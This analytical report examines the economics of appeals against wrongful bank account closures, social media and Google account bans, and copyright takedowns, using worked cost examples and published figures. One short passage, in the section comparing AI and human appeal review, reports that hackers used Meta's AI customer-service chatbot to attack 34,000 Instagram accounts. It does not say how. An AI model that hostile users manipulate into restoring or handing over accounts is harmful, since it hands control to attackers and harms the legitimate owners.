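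In 2024/25 the FCA fined two banks a total of more than £45.5 million for weak controls against financial crime, an average of about £22.75 million each. Suppose each launderer a bank misses raises its chance of such a fine by one in 5,000. A missed launderer then costs the bank £4,550 on average. Suppose also that an ordinary customer earns the bank £50 a year and would have stayed three more years, so wrongly closing the account costs it £150. Under the threshold rule, the bank should close any account whose owner is more than 3.2% likely to be a launderer (150/4,700).

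The alerts in the example are right 7.4% of the time. The bank can ignore an alert, close the account, or investigate by collecting documents and tracing the money. Suppose an investigation costs £200 and always reaches the correct answer. The table shows the bank's expected cost per alert for the ordinary customer and for one worth £1,500.

| Bank's choice | Customer worth £150 | Customer worth £1,500 |
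| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the account without investigating | £337 | £337 |
| Close it without investigating | £139 | £1,389 |
| Investigate, then decide | £200 | £200 |

The bank closes the first account and investigates the second. If the bank had to bear just £66 of the loss that a wrong closure causes each honest customer, investigating the first account would cost the same as closing it. A customer whose wages and rent go through the account could easily lose more than £66.

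These amounts are illustrative, and the result depends most on the one-in-5,000 figure. If it were one in 50,000, keeping either account without investigating would cost the bank only £34, so the bank should leave both customers alone. Regulators fine banks for poor systems rather than for each launderer they miss, so closing accounts in bulk may not protect a bank whose monitoring is bad. The rise in closures is consistent with banks seeing a high risk of a fine, but a rise in crime could also explain it.

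### Appealing against a secret reason

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who tell a customer about a suspicion report can commit the offence of *tipping off* if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The rule is meant to stop launderers from moving the money or destroying evidence, but it also keeps honest customers from learning what they need to explain. Someone who paid in £9,000 from selling a car could settle the matter with a receipt if she knew the deposit was the problem.

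Secrecy lowers d, the chance that a review finds the error, in the rule for one appeal. The reviewer sees the same file that led to the closure, and the customer can't supply the missing information. Secrecy also raises the cost of appeals because the people who appeal are less likely to be the ones with good cases. Honest customers may not appeal because they can't tell whether they have a case, while a launderer has a fair idea of what the bank found.

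Banks can still ask ordinary questions about where money came from, as long as they don't reveal that a report has been made. The best time to ask is before the decision, when a good answer can still prevent the closure. Afterwards, the customer may get only a vague reason. According to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*, the reasons the FCA found in 2024 for closing or refusing accounts included "non-specific financial crime concerns".

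### The new rules on notice and reasons

Until recently, a UK bank could close an account on two months' notice without explaining why. For open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, it must give 90 days' notice and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The rules also cover electronic-money accounts and the services shops use to take card payments, but providers can agree with corporate customers not to apply them, according to TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking*.

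According to Westminster Brief's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, the government argued for the change because customers who aren't told why their accounts were closed struggle to fix the problem or to know whether to complain. That argument is right, but the rules do least for the customers who most need a reason. They don't apply to accounts opened before the start date, and they contain exemptions so that banks can comply with financial-crime law, according to GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*.

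The exemptions may also tip off suspects. If a bank gives detailed reasons to every customer except those it suspects of crime, a customer who gets no reasons can infer that he is a suspect. A cautious bank might therefore make all its letters vague, or cite some other true reason, such as an out-of-date document, and either response would defeat much of the purpose of the rules.

Federal law similarly forbids American banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. The latest federal action concerns a separate issue, restrictions based on customers' political or religious views or their lawful business activities. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that nine large banks had had policies that may have restricted services on these grounds, according to International Business Times UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies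 That Could Restrict Customers* (2026).

Closures also drew attention in Britain because the politician Nigel Farage accused the private bank Coutts of moving to close his account over his views. The FCA then questioned 34 firms and found no account closed solely for political beliefs, according to Mortgage Solutions, though that finding relies on what the firms reported. Neither country's inquiry measured how often banks wrongly suspect customers of crime, which may well affect far more people.

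### Who complains, and who wins

A UK customer whose bank rejects a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to settle such disputes. This is an *outside review*, a review by a body the bank doesn't control. It is free for the customer, and the decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman can also look at evidence in confidence, which helps when the bank can't show it to the customer.

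Few people take account closures to the ombudsman. It received 3,858 complaints about them in 2023/24, up 44% in a year, according to City AM's *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*. Complaints from businesses rose faster, by 81% to 666, according to Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures*. Firms ended 408,218 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons that year, or about a hundred for every complaint. The share of these customers who complained was even smaller than that suggests, because the complaints also cover closures for other reasons. More recent totals don't separate out closures, but Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* shows that complaints of every kind about current accounts fell from 36,200 in 2024/25 to 32,900 in 2025/26.

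The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 36% of closure complaints in 2023/24, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years. The increase brought the rate close to that for all complaints consumers brought directly that year, which the Service reported as 38%.

Like any overturn rate, the 36% doesn't show how often banks were wrong. The ombudsman may also uphold a complaint because the bank handled the closure badly, even if its suspicion was reasonable. Most of these complaints may not involve suspected crime. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* describes a smaller category in the ombudsman's data, "restricted" closures, which covers suspected financial crime and people with political connections.

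### Does a fee per complaint make banks check sooner?

The Financial Ombudsman Service charges the bank £680 for each case, whether the bank wins or loses, according to its *Case fees*. The fee drops to £500 if a professional representative, such as a claims company, brought the case and the ombudsman did not find for the customer. Each bank also has a yearly allowance of £2,000, which covers roughly its first three cases. The service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* puts the average cost of a case at £991. The £680 fee covers about two-thirds of that, and an industry levy covers most of the rest.

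The bank can avoid the £680 fee by resolving the complaint before the customer goes to the ombudsman. Once the ombudsman starts to investigate, the bank owes the full fee even if it settles the next day. A flat fee can therefore encourage banks to review their decisions early, but once an investigation has started, their only reason to settle is to save some staff time.

For closures, even the early incentive is weak. If 1% of the honest customers in the example went to the ombudsman, the fee would add about £6 to the £139 cost of closing an ordinary account, while an investigation would still cost £200. The bank would investigate only if about 10% of them went to the ombudsman. Secrecy and low expectations keep that share down, so giving customers better information might achieve more than raising the fee.

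The evidence that the fee changes banks' behaviour is thin. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Creating a funding model for the future* reports that many respondents to the ombudsman's consultations said the fee encourages firms to reduce complaints, but this is opinion rather than a measured effect. A better test came in 2021, when the ombudsman changed another incentive and left the fee unchanged.

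The ombudsman publishes each large firm's *uphold rate*, the share of resolved complaints in which the customer got a better outcome than the firm had offered. Firms had said they were reluctant to settle because settling raised their rate. From November 2021 to March 2022, the ombudsman reported certain early settlements separately, and about 100 firms responded with nearly 7,000 offers, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Temporary changes to outcome reporting in our business-specific complaints data* (2023). More than 2,000 scam victims got their money back sooner. The firms already owed a fee on each case, so they weren't settling to avoid it.

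There was no comparison group, and firms were also trying to clear a pandemic backlog, so they might have made some of the offers anyway. Still, the episode suggests that published figures can matter more to firms than a fee they can no longer avoid. Using the figures this way has a drawback, since the ombudsman got quicker settlements by leaving some of the firms' errors out of the uphold rate.

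### Paying for weak complaints

Banks object mainly to paying the same fee for cases without merit as for any other. UK Finance (2022), the industry's trade body, made this complaint and warned against a system that pushes firms to settle when they owe the customer nothing. It cited FCA figures showing that only 8% of more than 244,000 claims handled by claims companies had succeeded, and that these companies spent about £10 managing a loan claim.

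The logic is sound, because a bank that expects a hopeless £300 claim to reach the ombudsman saves £380 by paying it. In the rule for one appeal, the fee raises L, the cost of leaving an error alone, but also lowers H, the cost of giving in to someone with no case. Banks are less likely to give in this way over closures. If the bank in the example thinks a customer is 50% likely to be a launderer, keeping him costs it £2,275 on average, so it won't keep his account open just to save £680.

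Fees on the complainant's side do seem to deter weak cases. Since April 2025 the ombudsman has charged professional representatives after their first few cases each year, initially £250 per case with £175 refunded if the customer won. Representatives abandoned 19% of their cases in the year before the change and 1% in the year after, while the share upheld rose from 25% to 37%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*. Many of the later cases were still open, and a pause in motor finance complaints makes the years harder to compare, but the changes are in the direction Shavell's argument about appeal fees predicts. Representatives also said they often dropped low-value cases, so the fee probably deterred some people with small but justified complaints.

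Charging banks only when they were wrong would answer their objection and come closer to Shavell's charge for uncorrected errors, but the ombudsman would then earn more by finding against them. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Evolving our funding model* (2025) considered a mild version, with illustrative fees of £740 when the customer wins and £620 when the bank does, and kept the gap small partly for this reason. It preferred to base fees on how far a case goes. In its example, a bank would pay £210 if it made an acceptable offer within 14 days of the start of the investigation, £550 if the case closed later but before a provisional assessment, and £690 after that. The ombudsman plans to introduce stage-based fees in 2027/28, subject to consultation and FCA approval.

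A discount of £480 would give banks a strong reason to settle quickly. The ombudsman wants quick settlements but also says the differences should be too small to pressure firms into settling, and these aims seem hard to reconcile. Respondents quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget Consultation 2026/27* also worried that firms would reject complaints at first and settle only with customers who went to the ombudsman.

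Suppose a bank owes each of 100 customers £300. Paying them all at once costs £30,000. If the bank rejects them all and 10 go to the ombudsman, paying those 10 and the ombudsman's fees costs £9,800 at the current fee of £680 per case, or £5,100 at the discounted fee of £210. Rejecting everyone saves the bank money if fewer than 31% of the customers go to the ombudsman at the current fee, or fewer than 59% at the discounted fee.

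## Social media and Google accounts banned by mistake

A social media account can hold twenty years of photographs or a freelancer's portfolio, or be the only place a small firm sells its products, yet the company may earn only a few dollars a month from showing the owner advertisements. If the company bans the account by mistake, the owner bears almost all of the loss. A social network can usually tell the owner why it closed the account, unlike a bank that suspects money laundering, which often can't, but it has little reason to pay someone to check the owner's side of the story.

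### From a flagged post to a lost account

Enforcement usually starts when software flags a post or another user reports it. Before the pandemic, YouTube normally had people check what its software flagged. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says its reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, so they caught these false positives before anyone needed to appeal.

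Most bans on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, follow either an accumulation of strikes or one very serious post. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, describes both routes in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a permanent ban. When Meta removes a post, it may give the account a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones remove access to features such as live video, and enough of them lead to a ban. Meta can also ban an account for a single post, such as one containing child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence.

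Strikes give some protection against error. If 9% of strikes were mistakes and the mistakes were independent, all five strikes would be wrong for only about six in a million accounts with five strikes. Real mistakes aren't independent, since someone who keeps posting the same kind of harmless picture may have it misread every time. But a ban for one post lacks even this limited protection. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted. People who write to the Board aren't a random sample, so the comments show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

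Some of these bans probably follow a hijacking. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, recounts a New York Times report on Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. In a case like that, the software can correctly flag a post that the account's owner didn't make. A reviewer who looks only at the post will confirm the ban. To find the error, the reviewer needs evidence of the hijacking, such as a login from a new country followed by a password change.

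Users can ask Meta to review a ban, but commenters told the Board that they couldn't find a way to appeal, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. According to Constantin, Meta took a week to reject her appeal and told her she could not request another review. The Board has no authority to hear appeals from banned users, and it received this case only because Meta referred it. Users in the European Union can take such disputes to an outside body. Elsewhere, the platform's decision is usually final unless the user sues.

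### What a free account is worth

Suppose an ordinary account earns a platform $4 a month, and a wrongly banned user breaks the rules by opening a new account with a different email address after three months. The platform loses $12, but the real loss may be smaller because advertisers who can't reach this user can spend the same money reaching another user on the platform. Unlike a landlord or an employer, the platform also doesn't need one person to leave before another can join.

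Now suppose a human review costs $4, finds 90% of errors, and wrongly reinstates 5% of the people the platform was right to ban. Each wrongful reinstatement costs the platform $20. Under the rule for one appeal, the platform breaks even on reviewing ordinary users' appeals if 42% of them are justified. If losing an account would cost the platform $2,000 because its owner's posts keep a large audience there, the break-even share is 0.3%. The platform should then review nearly every appeal from popular accounts, but it might ignore appeals from ordinary users even if a third of those appeals were justified.

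These amounts are guesses, and the results would differ for a platform with cheaper reviewers or more loyal users. But the gap between the two kinds of account is too wide for moderate changes in the numbers to close.

### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the pandemic sent many of the platforms' human reviewers home. YouTube could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could check or let software remove far more. It chose the software and accepted that some videos that didn't break its rules would be taken down. The figures below come from YouTube, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

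| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeal rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

The share of removals that were wrong probably rose, because the overturn rate doubled while the appeal rate barely changed, and YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy. The overturn rate alone would be weak evidence of how many decisions were wrong. If just 10% of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes, appeals corrected only about one in seven of them.

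YouTube put extra staff on appeals. It also made its mistakes less harmful by not issuing strikes for most videos that no person had reviewed. This costs a platform almost nothing and helps people who never appeal. Instagram is less able to soften its penalties because, the Board found, Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Meta restricts them from broadcasting live, a feature many people never use, and the next step is a permanent ban.

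Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that Facebook, by contrast, couldn't always offer appeals during the shortage, so the number of appeals fell sharply. Users could still register their disagreement, and Facebook reviewed many of these complaints. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that almost nobody got the chance to appeal. Meanwhile, the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in a quarter. But enforcement fell where it relied most on people. The number of posts about suicide and self-injury that Facebook acted on dropped from 1.7 million to 911,000.

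When human review became scarce, Facebook cut back on appeals while it automated more removals. The effect of the reviewer shortage is hard to isolate because both companies changed their software at the same time, and Rosen attributes much of the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in several languages. Facebook's figures also can't show how many errors it left uncorrected. *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) counts the posts Facebook restored, with and without an appeal, but the first count leaves out users who had no way to appeal. The digital-rights group EFF criticized the company for publishing little beyond raw totals. The software of 2020 was much worse than today's, so the episode is better evidence about how companies ration reviewers than about how often AI makes mistakes now.

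### Extra review for selected accounts

Meta has sometimes paid for careful review, but mainly for selected accounts. Its cross-check programme kept lists of accounts that included politicians, celebrities, journalists and Meta's business partners. If a post from a listed account seemed to break the rules, Meta left it up and sent it to additional human reviewers, whereas it would usually have removed an ordinary user's post at once.

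The Oversight Board examined Meta's cross-check programme in an opinion published in December 2022. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more directly to serve business interests, although Meta had described it as a way to protect human rights. Decisions took more than five days on average, and posts that broke the rules could spread in the meantime. Meta also hadn't shown the Board that it tracked whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

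We would expect this pattern if accounts that are more valuable to the operator get more review. Part of it also has an innocent explanation. Wrongly removing a journalist's report or a minister's statement deprives many readers of it, so society may want those decisions checked more carefully. This explains the extra review for business partners much less well. However, by the time of the Board's opinion, Meta had also added a second track that could select any user's posts for extra review.

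The Hansons' case doesn't fit as well. A business with nearly a million followers should have been worth a careful look, but Meta refused its appeal. Perhaps Meta's systems don't use an estimate of an account's value when handling appeals, or perhaps follower counts are a poor guide to that value. Either way, a company can fail to review even the cases where a review would be profitable.

Personal contacts can also get a case reviewed. In the Board's 2026 case, an Instagram user posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta found the posts and banned him only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board said that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Her complaint was about a violation Meta had missed (a false negative), but banned users face much the same problem. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under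 Oversight Board Review* says that most of them generally have no direct access to human review.

### Making people work for an appeal

A platform can also make human review manageable by reducing the number of appeals, provided that the people who give up are the ones without a case. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this on r/pics, a Reddit community for photographs with more than 29 million members. Users could appeal in one line, but the volunteer moderators had to search through each user's history to answer.

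AppealMod is a bot that replies to an appeal with a form. The user has to copy the reason for the ban, explain what happened, say what they would do differently, describe in their own words the rule they broke, and choose which of five sample comments the community should allow. The bot hides the appeal from the moderators until the user finishes the form. A person makes every final decision.

For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each banned user who appealed either to the usual process or to the bot.

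| | Usual process | AppealMod |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached a moderator | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that got a reply from a moderator | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those that reached a moderator | 11% | 32% |

The form typically took under five minutes, yet it cut the moderators' queue by 70%. It also removed the right appeals, at least by the moderators' standards. Only 9% of users whose first message was abusive finished the form, against 33% of the others. The researchers had also trained a simple model on 6,543 older appeals to predict success from the first message alone, and users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish. Shavell hoped an appeal fee would sort appeals in this way, though the form takes users' time instead of their money.

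The number of successful appeals hardly changed, but the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. The success rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 2.5 percentage points to a loss of about 5.5. A loss that large would mean that half of the people who would otherwise have succeeded gave up.

More importantly, this result may not predict how well a form would sort wrongful bans, because moderators often granted appeals when the user apologized or showed that they now understood the rules. Moderators sometimes discovered their own mistakes, such as missing a joke, but most of the form suits someone who broke a rule and is sorry. Someone who broke no rule has no good answer when asked what they would do differently. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed an earlier version of the form said they didn't know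 why they were banned. A form for finding errors would let users explain what the platform got wrong and attach proof.

Atreja and colleagues expect that a form would deter fewer people on a platform like Facebook, where a ban cuts the user off completely, than on r/pics, where banned users can still look at the pictures. Language models have weakened the test since 2022, because an insincere user can now produce a thoughtful apology in seconds. Some sincere users may also have given up because they struggled to write in English, though the researchers acknowledge they couldn't check this.

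### Meta hands more of the work to AI

Meta has focused on making review cheaper. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation firms. Large language models had already taken over about half of requests for human review in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content. The newspaper reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the motive and says the new models are better.

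It is unclear how much of the appeals process Meta has handed over to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that expert staff make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Constantin reports that Meta would give AI more power over both bans and appeals, and that it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. Both accounts could be true. If an employee approves an AI system's recommended rejection after a few seconds, a person has made the final decision but has barely reviewed the appeal. Meta could clarify this by publishing how long its reviewers spend on each appeal and how often they disagree with the system.

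More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Some users have tried to pay for human review. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells Canadian press reports about a Toronto woman whose accounts Meta shut in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed came with human support, but got another chatbot. Several people who commented to the Board had also tried the subscription without getting meaningful help.

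If a review costs less than $14.99, the usual objection that free accounts earn too little to justify one doesn't apply to users willing to pay that amount. The platform could refund the fee when the user wins, so that it doesn't profit from its own mistakes, but it would need to provide an actual reviewer.

### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, figures that heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* attributes to internal tests. The figures may well be right, but wrongful bans won't necessarily fall by 13%, because their number also depends on how much Meta removes. If human staff are wrong in 10% of removals, 13% fewer mistakes would lower that to 8.7%. If the new tools also remove 10% more posts, the total number of wrong removals falls by only about 4%.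 If cheap review leads Meta to remove 20% more, the total rises.

Meta properly measures the error rate of its removals. According to its *Precision* (2025), people recheck a sample of the posts on which the company has acted, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that just over 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, a figure that is small mainly because most posts never come close to breaking a rule. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the number of wrong removals in the third quarter of 2025 as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

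All of this concerns posts and gives no error rate for bans, which do far more damage. The rate for posts is a poor substitute. When a hijacker posts forbidden material from Rodney's account, removing the post counts as a correct decision, even though banning her is a mistake. The Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they ban for a single violation, and under which rule, which would be useful but would not show how many of the bans were wrong. To measure that, Meta would have to recheck a random sample of banned accounts and give reviewers the login history and the owner's explanation.

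Defending Meta's new tools, its spokesman said that older ones had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new AI. But the owners had appealed or pleaded for help in 2026, and this defence also doesn't explain why the mistakes were so hard to get corrected.

### Cheap appeals and repeated mistakes

AI review helps only if it can detect what the first system missed. The Board said that an appeal is not effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. An appeal needs something new, such as a written explanation, the account's login records, or a different model that makes different mistakes.

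The table shows what this is worth for 1,000 appeals, 300 of them justified. As before, each correction saves the platform $12 and each wrong reinstatement costs it $20. A human review costs $4 and an AI review costs 5 cents. In this example, an AI reviewer with new evidence finds 80% of errors, and one that mostly repeats the first decision finds 10%. In the bottom row, the AI with new evidence passes 300 appeals to a person, including 240 of the justified ones, and rejects the rest.

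| Who decides the appeal | Errors corrected | Wrong reinstatements | Cost of review | Platform's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 270 | 35 | $4,000 | −$1,460 |
| AI with new evidence | 240 | 35 | $50 | +$2,130 |
| AI that repeats the first decision | 30 | 7 | $50 | +$170 |
| AI screens, then a person decides | 216 | 3 | $1,250 | +$1,282 |

AI review can therefore let a platform afford appeals for accounts that would never justify paying a human reviewer. In this example, good AI review corrects nearly as many errors as human reviewers do, and the platform keeps open an appeals channel it would otherwise have closed. Requiring a human reviewer for every appeal could leave ordinary users worse off if the platform responded by hearing fewer appeals.

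As in the first worked example, though, a nearly useless AI reviewer also makes money. The platform could detect the problem by sending 100 of that AI's rejections to human reviewers, which would cost $400 and uncover about 25 errors. The better AI would earn the platform nearly $2,000 more per 1,000 appeals, so even a company that cared only about its own costs should want to run the test.

The platform earns less when a person makes the final decision than when the better AI works alone, unless wrong reinstatements cost it more than about $47 each. They might cost more than that, because a trick that works once on an AI that can restore accounts may work thousands of times, which makes the AI an attractive target. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. After an attack like that, a company may make its AI much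 stricter with everyone who asks for an account back, including the hackers' victims.

### One fault, thousands of bans

Software often makes mistakes in batches, so appeals have a value that a calculation for a single account leaves out. In July 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the fault may have caused around 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform. Meta had a similar problem on a different scale in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

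Reviewing 8,200 bans one by one at $4 each would cost about $33,000. But once a company finds their common cause, it can reverse them all, including those of people who never appealed. A sudden rise in appeals against bans under one rule is good evidence of such a fault. A platform that rejects appeals automatically without looking for patterns misses this warning and may keep banning innocent people for weeks. Reading a sample of appeals can therefore be worthwhile even when no single account is worth the cost of a review.

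Publicity can also give a company a reason to restore an account that is worth little to it. On 28 November 2026, a developer known as Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post. An employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, publicly promised to fix the problem, and Google restored the account within a day. It was only a secondary account, so its own value can hardly explain the speed. But Google stood to lose other developers, several of whom said they would stop using its AI models or keep them off their main accounts.

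Google said the ban was its mistake and had nothing to do with his use of AI. Its automated systems had wrongly detected signs of hijacking or abuse. The developers' fear was still reasonable, because losing a Google account can mean losing email, photographs and the means to reset passwords elsewhere. Another developer said that a frozen payments account had also stopped his income from advertising and from his YouTube channel. Google now says that users who misuse its AI tools will normally lose access only to that service, after a warning. Limiting a penalty to one service makes a mistake much less damaging, even if nobody reviews it.

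Rodney also got her accounts back through publicity. She had sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and written to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Cases like hers reach the news partly because a journalist got involved, so we can't tell from them how often platforms restore accounts without a journalist's help. They suggest, though, that a public complaint can succeed after the official appeal has failed. Relying on public complaints is an expensive way for a company to find its mistakes, and it favours people with large followings or a story that reporters like.

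Google's more useful response was to expand text-message verification, so that more suspended users can recover their accounts themselves. Like the checks for card payments, this costs very little and most honest people can pass it, though not someone who has lost the phone or whose hijacker has changed the number. It only settles doubts about who is using the account, so it can't help a user accused of posting something forbidden.

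## Copyright takedowns and an experiment that charged platforms for wrong removals

Copyright removals mostly start with someone else's complaint, whereas account bans usually start with the platform's own suspicion. A platform that ignores a copyright complaint can be sued, but removing a lawful video by mistake costs it very little, so it has good reason to accept complaints without checking them. Two researchers ran a laboratory experiment to test what happens when wrong removals also cost the platform money.

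### How notice and takedown works

In the United States, section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, protects a platform from damages for what its users upload, on certain conditions. A copyright holder or its agent can send the platform a notice that identifies the work, gives the copy's location, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. If the platform doesn't promptly remove the material, it loses its protection for that item.

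A platform that removes lawful material faces almost no legal risk. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, attribute this to disclaimers and the cost of litigation, and say platforms worry more about bad publicity.

An uploader can appeal by sending a *counter-notice*, a formal statement that she has the right to use the material. The platform forwards a valid counter-notice to the claimant, who has ten business days to show that it has gone to court. Otherwise the platform puts the material back. This form of review should cost the platform very little, because it doesn't have to work out who owns a song. The uploader takes on the risk instead, because she has to give her address, which the claimant can use to sue her.

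Claimants risk much less. They are liable if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing, but Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023) explain in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* that court decisions have left this penalty with almost no force. Sincere belief in a claim is a defence, even if the belief is unreasonable, and a cursory check is enough.

### Weak notices and few objections

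The best-known evidence on the quality of notices is now a decade old. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search. All the requests in the sample appeared to be automated, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender said it copied.

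A second sample, of requests about Google's image search, looked much worse, with 70% of requests raising serious doubts. But one person had sent 53% of the sample, and without those requests the share falls to about 37%. Some of the doubts were also about possible fair use, which a court might reject, so a doubtful request isn't necessarily wrong.

Platforms often comply even when a takedown request is wrong. Fiala and Husovec describe a 2004 test in which a researcher posted an 1871 work by the Dutch author Multatuli, with a statement that it was out of copyright. He then complained to ten internet providers on behalf of an invented copyright holder, and seven of them took the text down. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, but few wrong requests would be easier to spot.

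Few uploaders objected in the period these studies cover. Counter-notices were often less than 1% of removals, well below any plausible error rate. Grimmelmann and Zhang cite a survey of 1,296 people in which only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was mistaken.

TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 fifteen years earlier. Many were for pages that Google had never listed. Those requests hurt nobody, but they suggest that some senders check very little before they complain.

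### Who decides a dispute on YouTube

Most copyright enforcement on YouTube now happens without a legal notice. The platform's *Content ID* system compares uploads with files supplied by copyright holders and automatically claims the matches. The claimant can then block the video or collect its advertising revenue. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, such a claim usually affects only the video, while a removal after a legal notice can lead to a strike against the channel.

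According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, 4,454 copyright holders used Content ID that year and took the advertising revenue in over 90% of claims. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of these disputes, up from 60% in the first half of 2021. When a dispute was rejected and they appealed, they won 75% of the time.

The most detailed breakdown of copyright disputes comes from YouTube and covers the second half of 2023. Uploaders won 67% of disputes. The claimant, not YouTube, decides each dispute and has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant does nothing, YouTube releases the claim and counts this as a win for the uploader, so the 67% includes claims that nobody defended. An uploader who loses can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or file a legal removal request.

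| Stage | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content ID claims | 1,016 million | |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 4.18 million | 0.4% of claims |
| Disputes that uploaders lost | 1.41 million | 34% of disputes |
| Lost disputes that uploaders appealed | 84,665 | 6% of lost disputes |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 97,175 | 54% of appeals |
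| Counter-notices after a failed appeal | 2,996 | |

Deciding in the uploader's favour when the claimant doesn't respond corrects many errors without anyone reviewing them. It also costs YouTube very little, because the claimant bears most of c, the cost of review in the rule for one appeal. YouTube presumably keeps its share of the advertising revenue whoever wins, which makes L small as well. But a claimant that earns money from a video has a reason to reject a dispute even when the uploader is right.

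After losing a dispute, 94% of uploaders did not appeal, although most appeals succeeded. Some must have known they had no case. Others may have been afraid, since a failed appeal can end in a strike. EFF says creators fear losing their channels if they dispute claims. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* warns of penalties for repeated or malicious abuse of the process, and this warning probably deters some honest people as well as abusers.

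Anyone can use YouTube's public webform to request a legal removal, and uploaders contest these requests far more often than those made through YouTube's other tools. They sent counter-notices against 9.9% of webform removals in 2025, up from 7.5% in the second half of 2023. YouTube rejected more than 6% of the webform requests it received in 2025 as likely false claims of ownership.

YouTube also screens the counter-notices, and in the second half of 2023 it declined to forward 76% of them. Many were probably hopeless. In one example YouTube gives, the uploader wrote only that he had credited the copyright owner, which isn't the same as having permission. But the screening can also block valid counter-notices.

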